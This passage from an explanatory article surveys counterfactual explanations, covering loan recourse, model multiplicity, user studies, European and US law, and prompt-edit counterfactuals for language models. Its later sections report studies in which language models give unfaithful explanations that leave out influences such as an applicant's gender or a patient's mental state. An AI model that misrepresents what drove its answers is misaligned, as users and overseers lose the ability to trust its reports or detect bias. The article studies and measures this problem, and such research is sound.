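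On data about adults' incomes, group recourse with a small margin still worked 97% of the time at step 100, compared with 96% for the forecasting method. On data about criminal defendants, it worked 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the forecasting method, because the forecasts underestimated the trend. De Toni and colleagues could not test their method on real repeat applications, since banks rarely make such records public.

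### Equally accurate models that disagree

An applicant can also be refused again because the bank has replaced its model with an equally accurate one. Models with similar overall accuracy often make different predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the mortgage bank has a second model that predicts repayment as well as the first but approves anyone whose salary and balance add up to at least $107,500. The applicant, with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, is rejected by both. If she adds $5,000 to her balance, she satisfies the original model, but her total is only $105,000. She needs to add $7,500 to satisfy both.

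Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for changes that every model in a given set will accept:

minimise over x′ the largest value of ℓ(h(x′), 1) among models h in H, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ δ

H is the set of models, and ℓ is a loss that falls as a model's score for the new profile x′ rises. The search therefore tries to raise the lowest score any model in H gives x′, while keeping the cost c within a budget δ. It alternates between finding a change that works well under the models' current weights and giving more weight to models that give the changed profile a low score. The models can be of different types, such as linear models and neural networks.

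On German credit data, Jabbari used sets of 24 linear models and limited changes to a size of 2, enough to move one feature by two standard deviations. For the average model, 92.5% of people had a change within this limit that would win approval. Only 64.4% could win approval from every model, even with a different change for each, and 57.2% could do so with a single change. When no single change worked for all 24 models, the reason was usually that at least one model could not be satisfied within the limit, rather than that the models required conflicting changes. The search found a single change that worked for 57.1% of people, almost everyone who had one, and for 99.7% when the limit rose to 5.

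Advice that satisfies a known set of models may still fail on a new one. In a separate test with linear models and the same data, the success rate at a budget of 2 was 57% for the 24 models used in the search but 35.5% for 50 others. With 12 neural networks and a budget of 3, the rate fell from 94% to 20%. ElliCE, a method that guards against a continuous range of models, sometimes did much better on new ones. On another credit dataset, its advice satisfied all the new linear models for 99% of people, while Jabbari's method did so for none.

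Requiring recourse to satisfy many models can affect some groups more than others. In the criminal defendant data, the gap in success rates between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 percentage points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. In the other credit dataset, the gap between people under 40 and older people shrank from 36.7 to 19.6 points when the budget rose from 5 to 10. Many of the estimates were imprecise.

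Agreement between models is also not evidence of improvement. If all the models use the same symptom, changing it may produce the desired prediction from all of them, as it did with the refitted Covid models.

### Who pays for robustness?

In the mortgage examples, the applicant has to save more to follow robust advice. Improvement-focused recourse also takes more effort, between 1.3 and 8.4 times as much as following counterfactual explanations in the four simulated settings.

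Robustness can also leave her with fewer options. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports that stricter robustness requirements make the recommended changes harder and less varied, so that the advice mostly recommends the behaviour of the majority. The paper argues that developers should bear more of the burden by choosing model updates that keep earlier advice valid.

In the mortgage example, the bank could choose the original model over the equally accurate alternative and so keep its promise to the applicant who saved $5,000. But someone else with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $22,500 would get a loan under the alternative model, while he would be refused under the original, where his score is $197,500.

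## Do these explanations help people understand and contest decisions?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand and contest decisions, but did not test whether people could use them this way. Psychologists have since run controlled experiments on understanding, and the results depend on what they measure, because someone may like an explanation without being able to predict the model's next decision, or may predict the model well without making better decisions herself. Contesting a decision also depends on the law and on what kind of mistake the person suspects.

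### Predicting an app and deciding for oneself

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones that had the same content. A counterfactual explanation might be that a woman would have been over the alcohol limit if she had drunk on an empty stomach. The matching causal explanation is that she was under the limit because she drank on a full stomach.

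Some participants read about SafeLimit, an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten. Others read about ChemSafe, a fictional app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe uses the same numbers and logic, but its features have unfamiliar technical names.

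In the first experiment, 177 people each saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases without explanations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful. The type of explanation accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared). But the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people predicted the app's output. Their accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals.

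In the second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the new cases described themselves, and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The decisions of those who had read counterfactual explanations matched the app's more often, but the type of explanation accounted for only 3% of the remaining variation. Celar and Byrne counted a matching decision as accurate, so a cautious person who declined to drive when just under the limit was marked wrong. They excluded 49 people with very strict views about such risks.

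Counterfactual explanations had an advantage only when the app's verdict was favourable. When it was unfavourable, people who had read causal explanations did better. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is most useful when it mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactual explanations do this when the verdict is favourable, and causal explanations do it when the verdict is unfavourable. If they are right, a refused loan applicant might learn more from a causal explanation.

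However, the same figures could mean that counterfactual explanations made people more willing to take the risk. People who had read them were about 15 percentage points more likely than the other group to say yes when the app judged it safe, but also about 8 points more likely to say yes when it did not, which is a worse mistake for a driver than wrongly saying no.

Two further experiments, with 370 people in total, reversed all the apps' verdicts and explanations. People who read about alcohol rated the explanations much less helpful than people who read about chemicals did, and they agreed with the app in only 42% to 43% of the new cases. For chemicals the figure was 52% to 53%, close to what guessing would give. Neither type of explanation did better than the other. People seem to have recognised bad explanations by comparing them with what they already knew. An applicant who knows little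 about credit scoring could not do this.

### Categories and quantities

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with SafeLimit, in which 127 people predicted the app's decisions in 40 cases and then in 40 new ones. In the first 40, participants received feedback and an explanation after each answer, except for a control group that saw the app's decisions without any explanation. In the new cases, nobody received feedback or explanations.

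Across both halves, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and no explanation was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two more correct answers in every 40.

The groups differed more in satisfaction and trust. People who read counterfactual explanations scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on satisfaction and 0.88 higher on trust than those who read causal ones. But the counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the control group on either. People may therefore have disliked the causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", more than they liked the counterfactual ones.

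| Comparison | Ratings | Predicting the app | Own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual and none (Warren and colleagues) | No significant difference | Better with counterfactual, by 4.6 points | Not measured |
| Counterfactual and causal (Warren and colleagues) | Higher for counterfactual | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Counterfactual and causal (Celar and Byrne, first experiment) | Higher for counterfactual | No significant difference | Not measured |
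| Counterfactual and causal (Celar and Byrne, second experiment) | No significant difference | Not measured | Closer to the app with counterfactual |
| Counterfactual and causal, app always wrong (Celar and Byrne) | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. From the first half of the experiment to the second, people got better at judging cases by gender or by whether the person had eaten, but not by weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. This happened whichever explanation they read, and even if they read none.

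Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of different values for each feature may be responsible. Their cases included 60 drinking times and 36 weights, but only two values for each categorical feature. Most features in loan explanations, such as income and savings, are also quantities. According to the paper, none of the more than 100 methods in the literature gave priority to categorical features.

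### Few methods had been tested on people

These experiments used simple explanations prepared by the researchers, so they do not show whether one search method gives more useful explanations than another. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers describing 100 methods. Only 36 of the papers included a user study. In 25, the study tested the method the paper proposed, and in seven it compared that method with another.

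Designers have therefore mostly chosen criteria such as closeness and sparsity by intuition. When Maximilian Förster and colleagues tested sparsity in a series of studies, they found that people preferred explanations with two or three changed features to those with only one. Keane and colleagues also knew of no study establishing which distance measure matches people's sense of how close two cases are.

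Recent experiments do not settle whether the explanations improve understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactual explanations, or counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values instead of a single one. Only the people given ranges did significantly better than the control group, on both understanding of the model and behavioural trust. The experiment therefore did not confirm earlier findings that favoured ordinary counterfactual explanations. It also does not by itself show that ranges are better than single values, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even if the two differ very little.

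Other recent studies ask people for their opinions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 people rate qualities of explanations, such as how satisfying they were, to compare the ratings with standard computational measures. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, whether they preferred causal or counterfactual explanations of events in a smart home. Such ratings can help designers choose a format, but people may feel they understand a system when they do not.

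Warren and colleagues describe an example of this from an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app. People who received rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative reported a better understanding of it than the control group did. But they were no better at predicting the app's advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

### From the model to the world

In the earlier X-ray example, the metal token affected the model's prediction but not the patient's health. Someone reading a counterfactual explanation could easily confuse these two kinds of effect.

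Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Each participant considered nine features, including an advanced degree, hours of sleep, expensive clothes, a penthouse apartment and an office plant.

One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

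Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The first question was about correlation, and the second was meant to measure belief about causes.

People who had read the explanations were significantly more willing to recommend the changes than either of the other groups, but they did not rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did. So the explanations changed their advice without a matching change in their beliefs about correlation. The exceptions were the degree and the choice between public and private sector, which people were already inclined to recommend.

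The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. Half of them also read a note that AI systems learn correlations, which are not necessarily causal. Those in this half who received counterfactual explanations also read that the explanations were about correlations. With the note, their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

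Recommendations measure causal beliefs only indirectly. Tom had asked for help, so some participants may have taken the explanations as suggestions and passed them on without believing that an office plant raises salary. This distinction might not matter much for a real applicant, who could waste the same effort whether she believed the explanation or just followed it as a suggestion.

The explanations in this experiment already stated that the AI system "would have predicted" a higher salary, yet people still gave different advice about how to raise actual salaries. Careful wording about the model may not be enough. A lender might also need to warn applicants explicitly that the decision can change without any change in their ability to repay. The experiments tested the warning only on judgements made a few minutes later.

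### Explanations under European law

Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring only a general overview of how an automated system works. The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit was not good enough.

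The case concerned the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15(1)(h). The Court held that this entitles a person to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. One purpose of the explanation is to enable her to contest the decision.

A company cannot meet this requirement just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since most people would not understand either. The Court added that it might be enough in a case like this one to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

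But the Court left it to the Austrian court to decide whether that would be enough here, and did not hold that any single counterfactual explanation meets the requirement. "With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan" shows how one change affects the result, but not which other data the company used or how they affected it. Several explanations covering different features would come closer to describing the procedure and principles.

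The Court also rejected a general exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions can apply to a credit score even when a bank employee makes the final decision on the loan. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency therefore cannot avoid the rules just because someone else formally refuses the loan.

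Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing credit. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

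A counterfactual explanation could help describe the main elements of a decision, but it does not explain the system's role in that decision. For example, if a bank employee can overrule the system's score, the applicant would also need to know whether the employee considered doing so.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, loan applicants may not be able to rely on it before then.

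### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give their principal reasons, and those reasons must be specific. A lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants. It also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. The lender also doesn't have to say what value would have been enough, so the notice can contain much less information than a counterfactual explanation.

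The notice and the counterfactual explanation may also name different features. For lenders that use a scoring system, one method in the commentary is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed and pick the factors on which she scored furthest below their average.

Suppose that people who just qualify for the mortgage in the earlier example have an average salary of $90,000 and an average balance of $27,000. The refused applicant has $75,000 and $25,000, and the bank multiplies balances by five:

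| | Points for salary | Points for balance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of those who just passed | 90,000 | 135,000 |
| Refused applicant | 75,000 | 125,000 |
| Shortfall | 15,000 | 10,000 |

By this method, her salary is the first reason for the refusal. But the smallest dollar change that would have got her the loan was an extra $5,000 in her account. Both are accurate, because the notice compares her with other applicants and the counterfactual explanation compares her with an altered version of herself.

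### Correcting an error and alleging discrimination

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations and other common methods are of limited value for contesting decisions. It treats contestation as the counterpart of recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the model judged her correctly and wants to know what to change, whereas one who contests a refusal believes she would have repaid the loan and wants the lender to correct its decision.

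Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, sets a similar standard. A decision is contestable if the person receives enough information to support a demand that it be revoked. Whether a counterfactual explanation provides this depends on what went wrong.

Suppose a lender requires an income of £40,000, but £45,000 from residents of one district, where most people belong to an ethnic minority. An applicant from this district earns £46,000, but a clerk recorded her income as £36,000. The lender refuses her and explains that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

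This explanation helps her correct the error by directing her to the income field. She can then send the lender her payslips and ask for a new decision.

But the same explanation does not reveal that the lender requires a higher income in her district than elsewhere, where £40,000 is enough. Her address would not appear in a list of single changes that would have reversed the decision, because the lender would have refused anyone with a recorded income of £36,000, wherever they lived. If the lender corrects her income and grants the loan, she may never find out about the rule.

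Her neighbour earns £42,000, and the lender has recorded his income correctly. He is also refused and receives the same explanation, although someone with his income in another district would get the loan. The lender could truthfully have told him that he would have got the loan if he had lived elsewhere, but it chooses which explanation to send and has little reason to choose that one.

Even if he did receive it, the explanation would give him a reason to investigate but would not prove discrimination. It would show that the lender considers his address, not his ethnicity. To allege indirect discrimination under EU law, he would have to show that an apparently neutral rule puts members of his ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. That generally requires a comparison between groups, but his explanation covers only him. The lender could then try to justify the rule, for instance with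 evidence that people in the district default more often, and the explanation would not help him respond.

An auditor could learn more by submitting many pairs of applications that differ only in the district. Each pair would test a counterfactual about the model, and together they would reveal the extra £5,000. The auditor would still need information about the applicants to find out how the rule affects different ethnic groups.

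Even when outcomes are equal, a model may treat groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, so comparing approvals would reveal no difference, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that methods which explain a model after training cannot certify that it reasons fairly, partly because fairness in this sense depends on causal assumptions that observational data cannot establish. Even without proving that a model is fair, an explanation can still provide evidence that it is unfair, as when the law school network's predictions for black students changed with their recorded race. This was possible because race was one of the network's inputs. The lender's model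 has no field for ethnicity, so no change to a single application could directly reveal a similar dependence.

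## What do changed prompts reveal about a language model?

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and continues it one token at a time. Unlike the input to the lender's model, the prompt has no fields that an auditor could change one at a time. An employer might give such a model a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. Anyone who can submit the CV can also submit an altered one and compare the answers, much as the clerk did with the loan form, but it is difficult to decide how to alter it.

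### Edits to a text

Any token in a page of text can be changed, but most changes produce nonsense or make no difference to a reader. The smallest edit that reverses a model's decision may be one of these changes. If deleting a comma turned a rejection into an invitation, the edit would be valid, close and sparse, but the applicant would learn only that the model is erratic.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt edits that explain surprising outputs. Some changes in output had no apparent reason, as when slight rewording changed the heroine of a generated story from Sarah to Anna. Other changes were informative. In one test, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, although the parameter names suggest a maximum of 10.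 The names apparently misled the model, which misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

Distance is also harder to define for text. Adding "not" before "good" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. Researchers therefore often study concepts, such as an applicant's gender or experience, instead of individual tokens. But a concept may appear in several places, and changing it may make other parts of the text implausible.

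### One applicant, several CVs

Suppose Maria's CV describes six years as an engineer, two years at home after her son was born, and her role as chair of her firm's women's network. An auditor wants to know how her gender affects a language model's decision, and prepares three altered CVs. The probabilities here are invented:

| Version of the CV | Probability of an interview |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
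| Name and pronouns changed to a man's | 53% |
| The women's network also becomes a staff network | 56% |
| The two years at home also become two years of work | 70% |

The first edit produces a man who chairs a women's network. The model may be responding to this unusual combination as well as to his gender. The second edit avoids the problem by changing the women's network to a staff network, but the two are not exactly equivalent, so some of the six-point difference from the original may come from that change.

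In the third edit, the auditor tries to show what Maria's CV would have looked like if she had been a man. The auditor has assumed that a man in her position would have kept working, which cannot be determined from the CV. Like recourse, this kind of edit requires a causal model of the person's world.

If the employer wants to know whether the model treats men and women differently when their careers are the same, the second edit is the relevant one. The third also includes the effect of gender on careers. A model that ignored names and pronouns could still favour men in this comparison by rewarding uninterrupted work.

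In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created artificial CVs of the third kind. They wrote a structural causal model in which gender affects an applicant's quality only through other features, such as education and work experience. When they changed an applicant's gender, they recalculated these features before GPT-4o wrote the new CV.

They then measured how much each change affected predictions of whether the applicant was weak, qualified or outstanding. Changing the applicant's gender shifted GPT-4o's predictions by an average of 0.21, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability across the three classes. The corresponding effect in the causal model was 0.37. A small Qwen 2.5 model trained on the artificial CVs came close, with 0.36.

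Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o responds less to demographic details because of training meant to reduce bias. But the CVs also differed in education and experience, so a low figure could mean that GPT-4o gives those less weight. GPT-4o was also not trained on these data, and there was no particular reason for its outputs to match the invented equations.

### The effect of a concept

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined the effect of a concept on a model's output for an individual text. Let x be the text, C a concept that currently has the value c, and u the writer's circumstances, such as one evening at a restaurant. The effect of changing C to c′ is

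E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

where f gives the model's scores for the possible outputs. The first term is an average because a writer could describe the same evening in many ways. In practice, researchers obtain one rewritten text x′ and calculate f(x′) − f(x). Averaging this difference over many texts gives the concept's general effect.

To get the rewritten texts, Abraham and colleagues paid people to edit restaurant reviews. Each edit was supposed to change only what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster" in a review that still praised the decor and complained about the waiter. The researchers started with 2,299 reviews and ended with 15,089 texts. Five people then rated each text, and in 99% of cases most of them agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

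The ratings make it possible to compare a concept's effect on readers with its effect on a model. The table shows how much the average rating, on a five-star scale, rose when an edit turned a complaint into praise. The model is BERT, an early language model that the researchers had trained to predict the ratings.

| Concept | Rise in readers' ratings | Rise in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
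| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the four concepts correctly, but its response to service was about 45% larger than the readers'. Abraham and colleagues still conclude that BERT had captured the real effects.

They also tested whether explanation methods could predict the measured effects without seeing the rewritten reviews. As a baseline, they found another real review with the desired opinions and compared the model's outputs for the two reviews. If the original praised the food and criticised the service, the baseline might use a different customer's review that criticised both. This simple comparison did better overall than the six published methods, and only two of them matched it on any measure.

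### Counterfactuals written by another model

Human editing is slow and expensive. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposed asking a language model to change one concept in a text while preserving others that could distort the comparison. This worked very well but required running the language model for every explanation. The paper also proposed a matching method that needs less computation. Like the CEBaB baseline, it looks for a suitable existing text, but it uses a similarity measure learned with a language model's help.

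On CEBaB, the generated texts gave better estimates than matching. Toker and colleagues found the reverse on their own data, which cover CVs, medical posts and interviews with nurses about violence at work. They scored each method by its error in estimating effects and by how often it correctly ordered the effects of two changes. These are averages across five models and three datasets:

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order |
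|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity learned from the prediction task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 69% |
| Text generated by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |

Guessing would get the order right about half the time, so the generated texts were of little use for this purpose. Even the best method had an error of 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the task.

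Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because people wrote its counterfactuals and the models imitate human editing. On the newer data, the correct counterfactual depends on the causal equations, so a realistic edit can give a poor estimate if it changes the wrong details or changes the right ones by the wrong amount.

The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one concept and kept the others fixed, as in the second edit to Maria's CV, while Toker and colleagues let the change affect other concepts that depend on it, as in the third. Matching may have an advantage on their data, because the texts it retrieves were generated by the same artificial process as the correct answers. The results do not show which method would work best on real CVs.

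### What random sampling changes

Language models often choose each token at random, using probabilities calculated from the preceding text. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so when an answer changes after the prompt is edited, the edit may not be the cause.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 runs, the model chose the younger applicant 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and left everything else unchanged. The model chose the younger applicant, now a man, 30% of the time.

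A single run with each prompt would have been weak evidence. The probability that two independent runs of the original prompt give different answers is

2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 38%

With one run before the swap and one after it, the probability of different answers is

0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.30 ≈ 60%

An auditor who saw one changed answer could not tell whether the swap or chance caused it, so the claim "The answer would have been different" is too strong. The repeated runs support the claim that swapping the genders lowers the probability of choosing the younger applicant from about 74% to about 30%. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of this 44-point difference is about six points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

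Karvonen and colleagues run each prompt 30 times. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the frequency moves by at most 15. They discard cases in between, which is sensible because the standard error of the difference in frequency between two sets of 30 runs can reach 13 points.

Researchers can also set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so the prompt should determine the answer, as in a fixed classifier. But a single answer doesn't show the probabilities. An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% changes the answer, but another edit that lowers it from 95% to 55% does not. Repeated runs at the ordinary temperature would show that the second edit has the larger effect.

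A language model's output probabilities describe its possible answers to a prompt, not the answer it gives in any one run. Whether changing the prompt would have changed a particular answer also depends on whether the random draws stay the same.

### Explanations that omit an influence

The explanations GPT-3.5 gave for its choices between the nurses often mentioned age and skills but never gender, although the swap showed that gender had a large effect. An explanation is unfaithful if it misrepresents what influenced the output.

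To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. One is the effect of changing the concept, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers' probabilities before and after:

effect = Σ p′(y) × ln(p′(y) / p(y))

Here p(y) is the original probability of answer y, and p′(y) is its probability after the edit. The result is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged. For the nurses, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages over them.

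The other number is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. A score of 1 means that mentions of a concept increase in proportion to its effect.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-4o wrote the altered questions. The brackets give 90% credible intervals:

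| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which man was incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the description was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute the original answer partly to safety training, which the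 explanations did not mention.

Claude's explanations of its answers to a medical question always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on the answers, but never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, at 0.32.

The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated. If someone removes Maria's gender from her CV but leaves the women's network, the model can still infer her gender. Gender would then seem to matter less than it does.

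### Counterfactuals that models give for their own decisions

A user can also ask a language model what change to the input would have changed its answer. The user can easily check the reply by submitting the altered input in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer. Checking whether the change was the smallest possible is much harder, since nobody can test every alternative text.

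*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features. Seven models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one and, for any input, find the nearest one with the opposite answer.

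They first asked each model to revise the input so that its answer would change, and then separately asked for the smallest revision that would change it. The table shows how often the answer changed after each request for five of the models, with the ordinary request listed first.

| Model | Income | House price | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 40% | 100%, 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 52% | 100%, 19% | 100%, 19% |
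| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 67% | 100%, 18% | 100%, 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 10% | 78%, 21% | 91%, 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 15% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 25% |

The ordinary request usually produced valid counterfactuals, but the changes were much larger than necessary. In 46% of its attempts to make a house expensive, o3 proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a revision is valid but reveals almost nothing about where the model's cut-off lies. Across all models and tasks, only 3% of revisions were as small as possible.

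When asked for the smallest revision, the models usually changed too little. The revisions that worked were close to the minimum, partly because many started near the cut-off. The share that matched a smallest possible change rose to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues concluded that arithmetic was not the main cause of the failures, because o3 identified the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Unstable answers did not explain the failures either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed revisions failed under every wording.

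A more likely cause is that the models did not predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never explicitly tried to predict its answer, and it often referred to the decision as if another system had made it. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

### Later results

All the models in that experiment date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect larger models to do better, although its ten models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are no newer. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answers.

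The edits succeeded between 3% and 96.5% of the time, depending on the model, task and instructions. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. With the basic instructions, the largest Qwen model reversed its answer in 94% of cases on both tasks, while the smallest Llama model did so in 3% of cases on film reviews and 22% on sentences.

These instructions also asked for minimal changes, yet the larger models did far better than those in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well past the point where it becomes positive, but adding a bedroom to a house may not bring it to the $1.5 million cut-off. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

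When the models were asked to list the words that led to their answer and then change only those, their edits generally became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as relevant, but did not reverse the answer more reliably. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a person without showing more accurately what would change the model's answer.

Success rates were lower on medical cases. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each proposed counterfactuals for 150 clinical questions, and only 228 of the 900 (25%) were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded in more than 60% of cases, so the other five averaged about 17%. In 57% of the failures, the edit did not change the direction of the answer. In another 26%, the edit changed the case too broadly, which the other experiments would not have counted against validity.

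Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of edited prompts, then asked them whether new edits would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt not covered in training, and performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations.

The models may have learned to predict their own behaviour without learning to observe their own workings. In a further test, researchers trained two smaller models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. With the same training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did itself. The researchers found no evidence that either model had private access to the causes of its answers.

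Claude Opus 4.8 also received three tools that describe a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt. Opus predicted the effects of edits no better with any of these tools than by reading the conversation alone. Their descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. The test excluded methods that change activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

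## How do interventions inside a model differ?

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 described a model's activations but did not alter them. Researchers who have a model's weights can also overwrite an activation partway through a run and see how the output changes. This can reveal differences between models that respond identically to every input.

### A network as a causal model

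A simple neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, applies a fixed function to it and passes on the result. These calculations form a structural causal model with one equation per unit:

unit := function(weighted sum of the previous layer)

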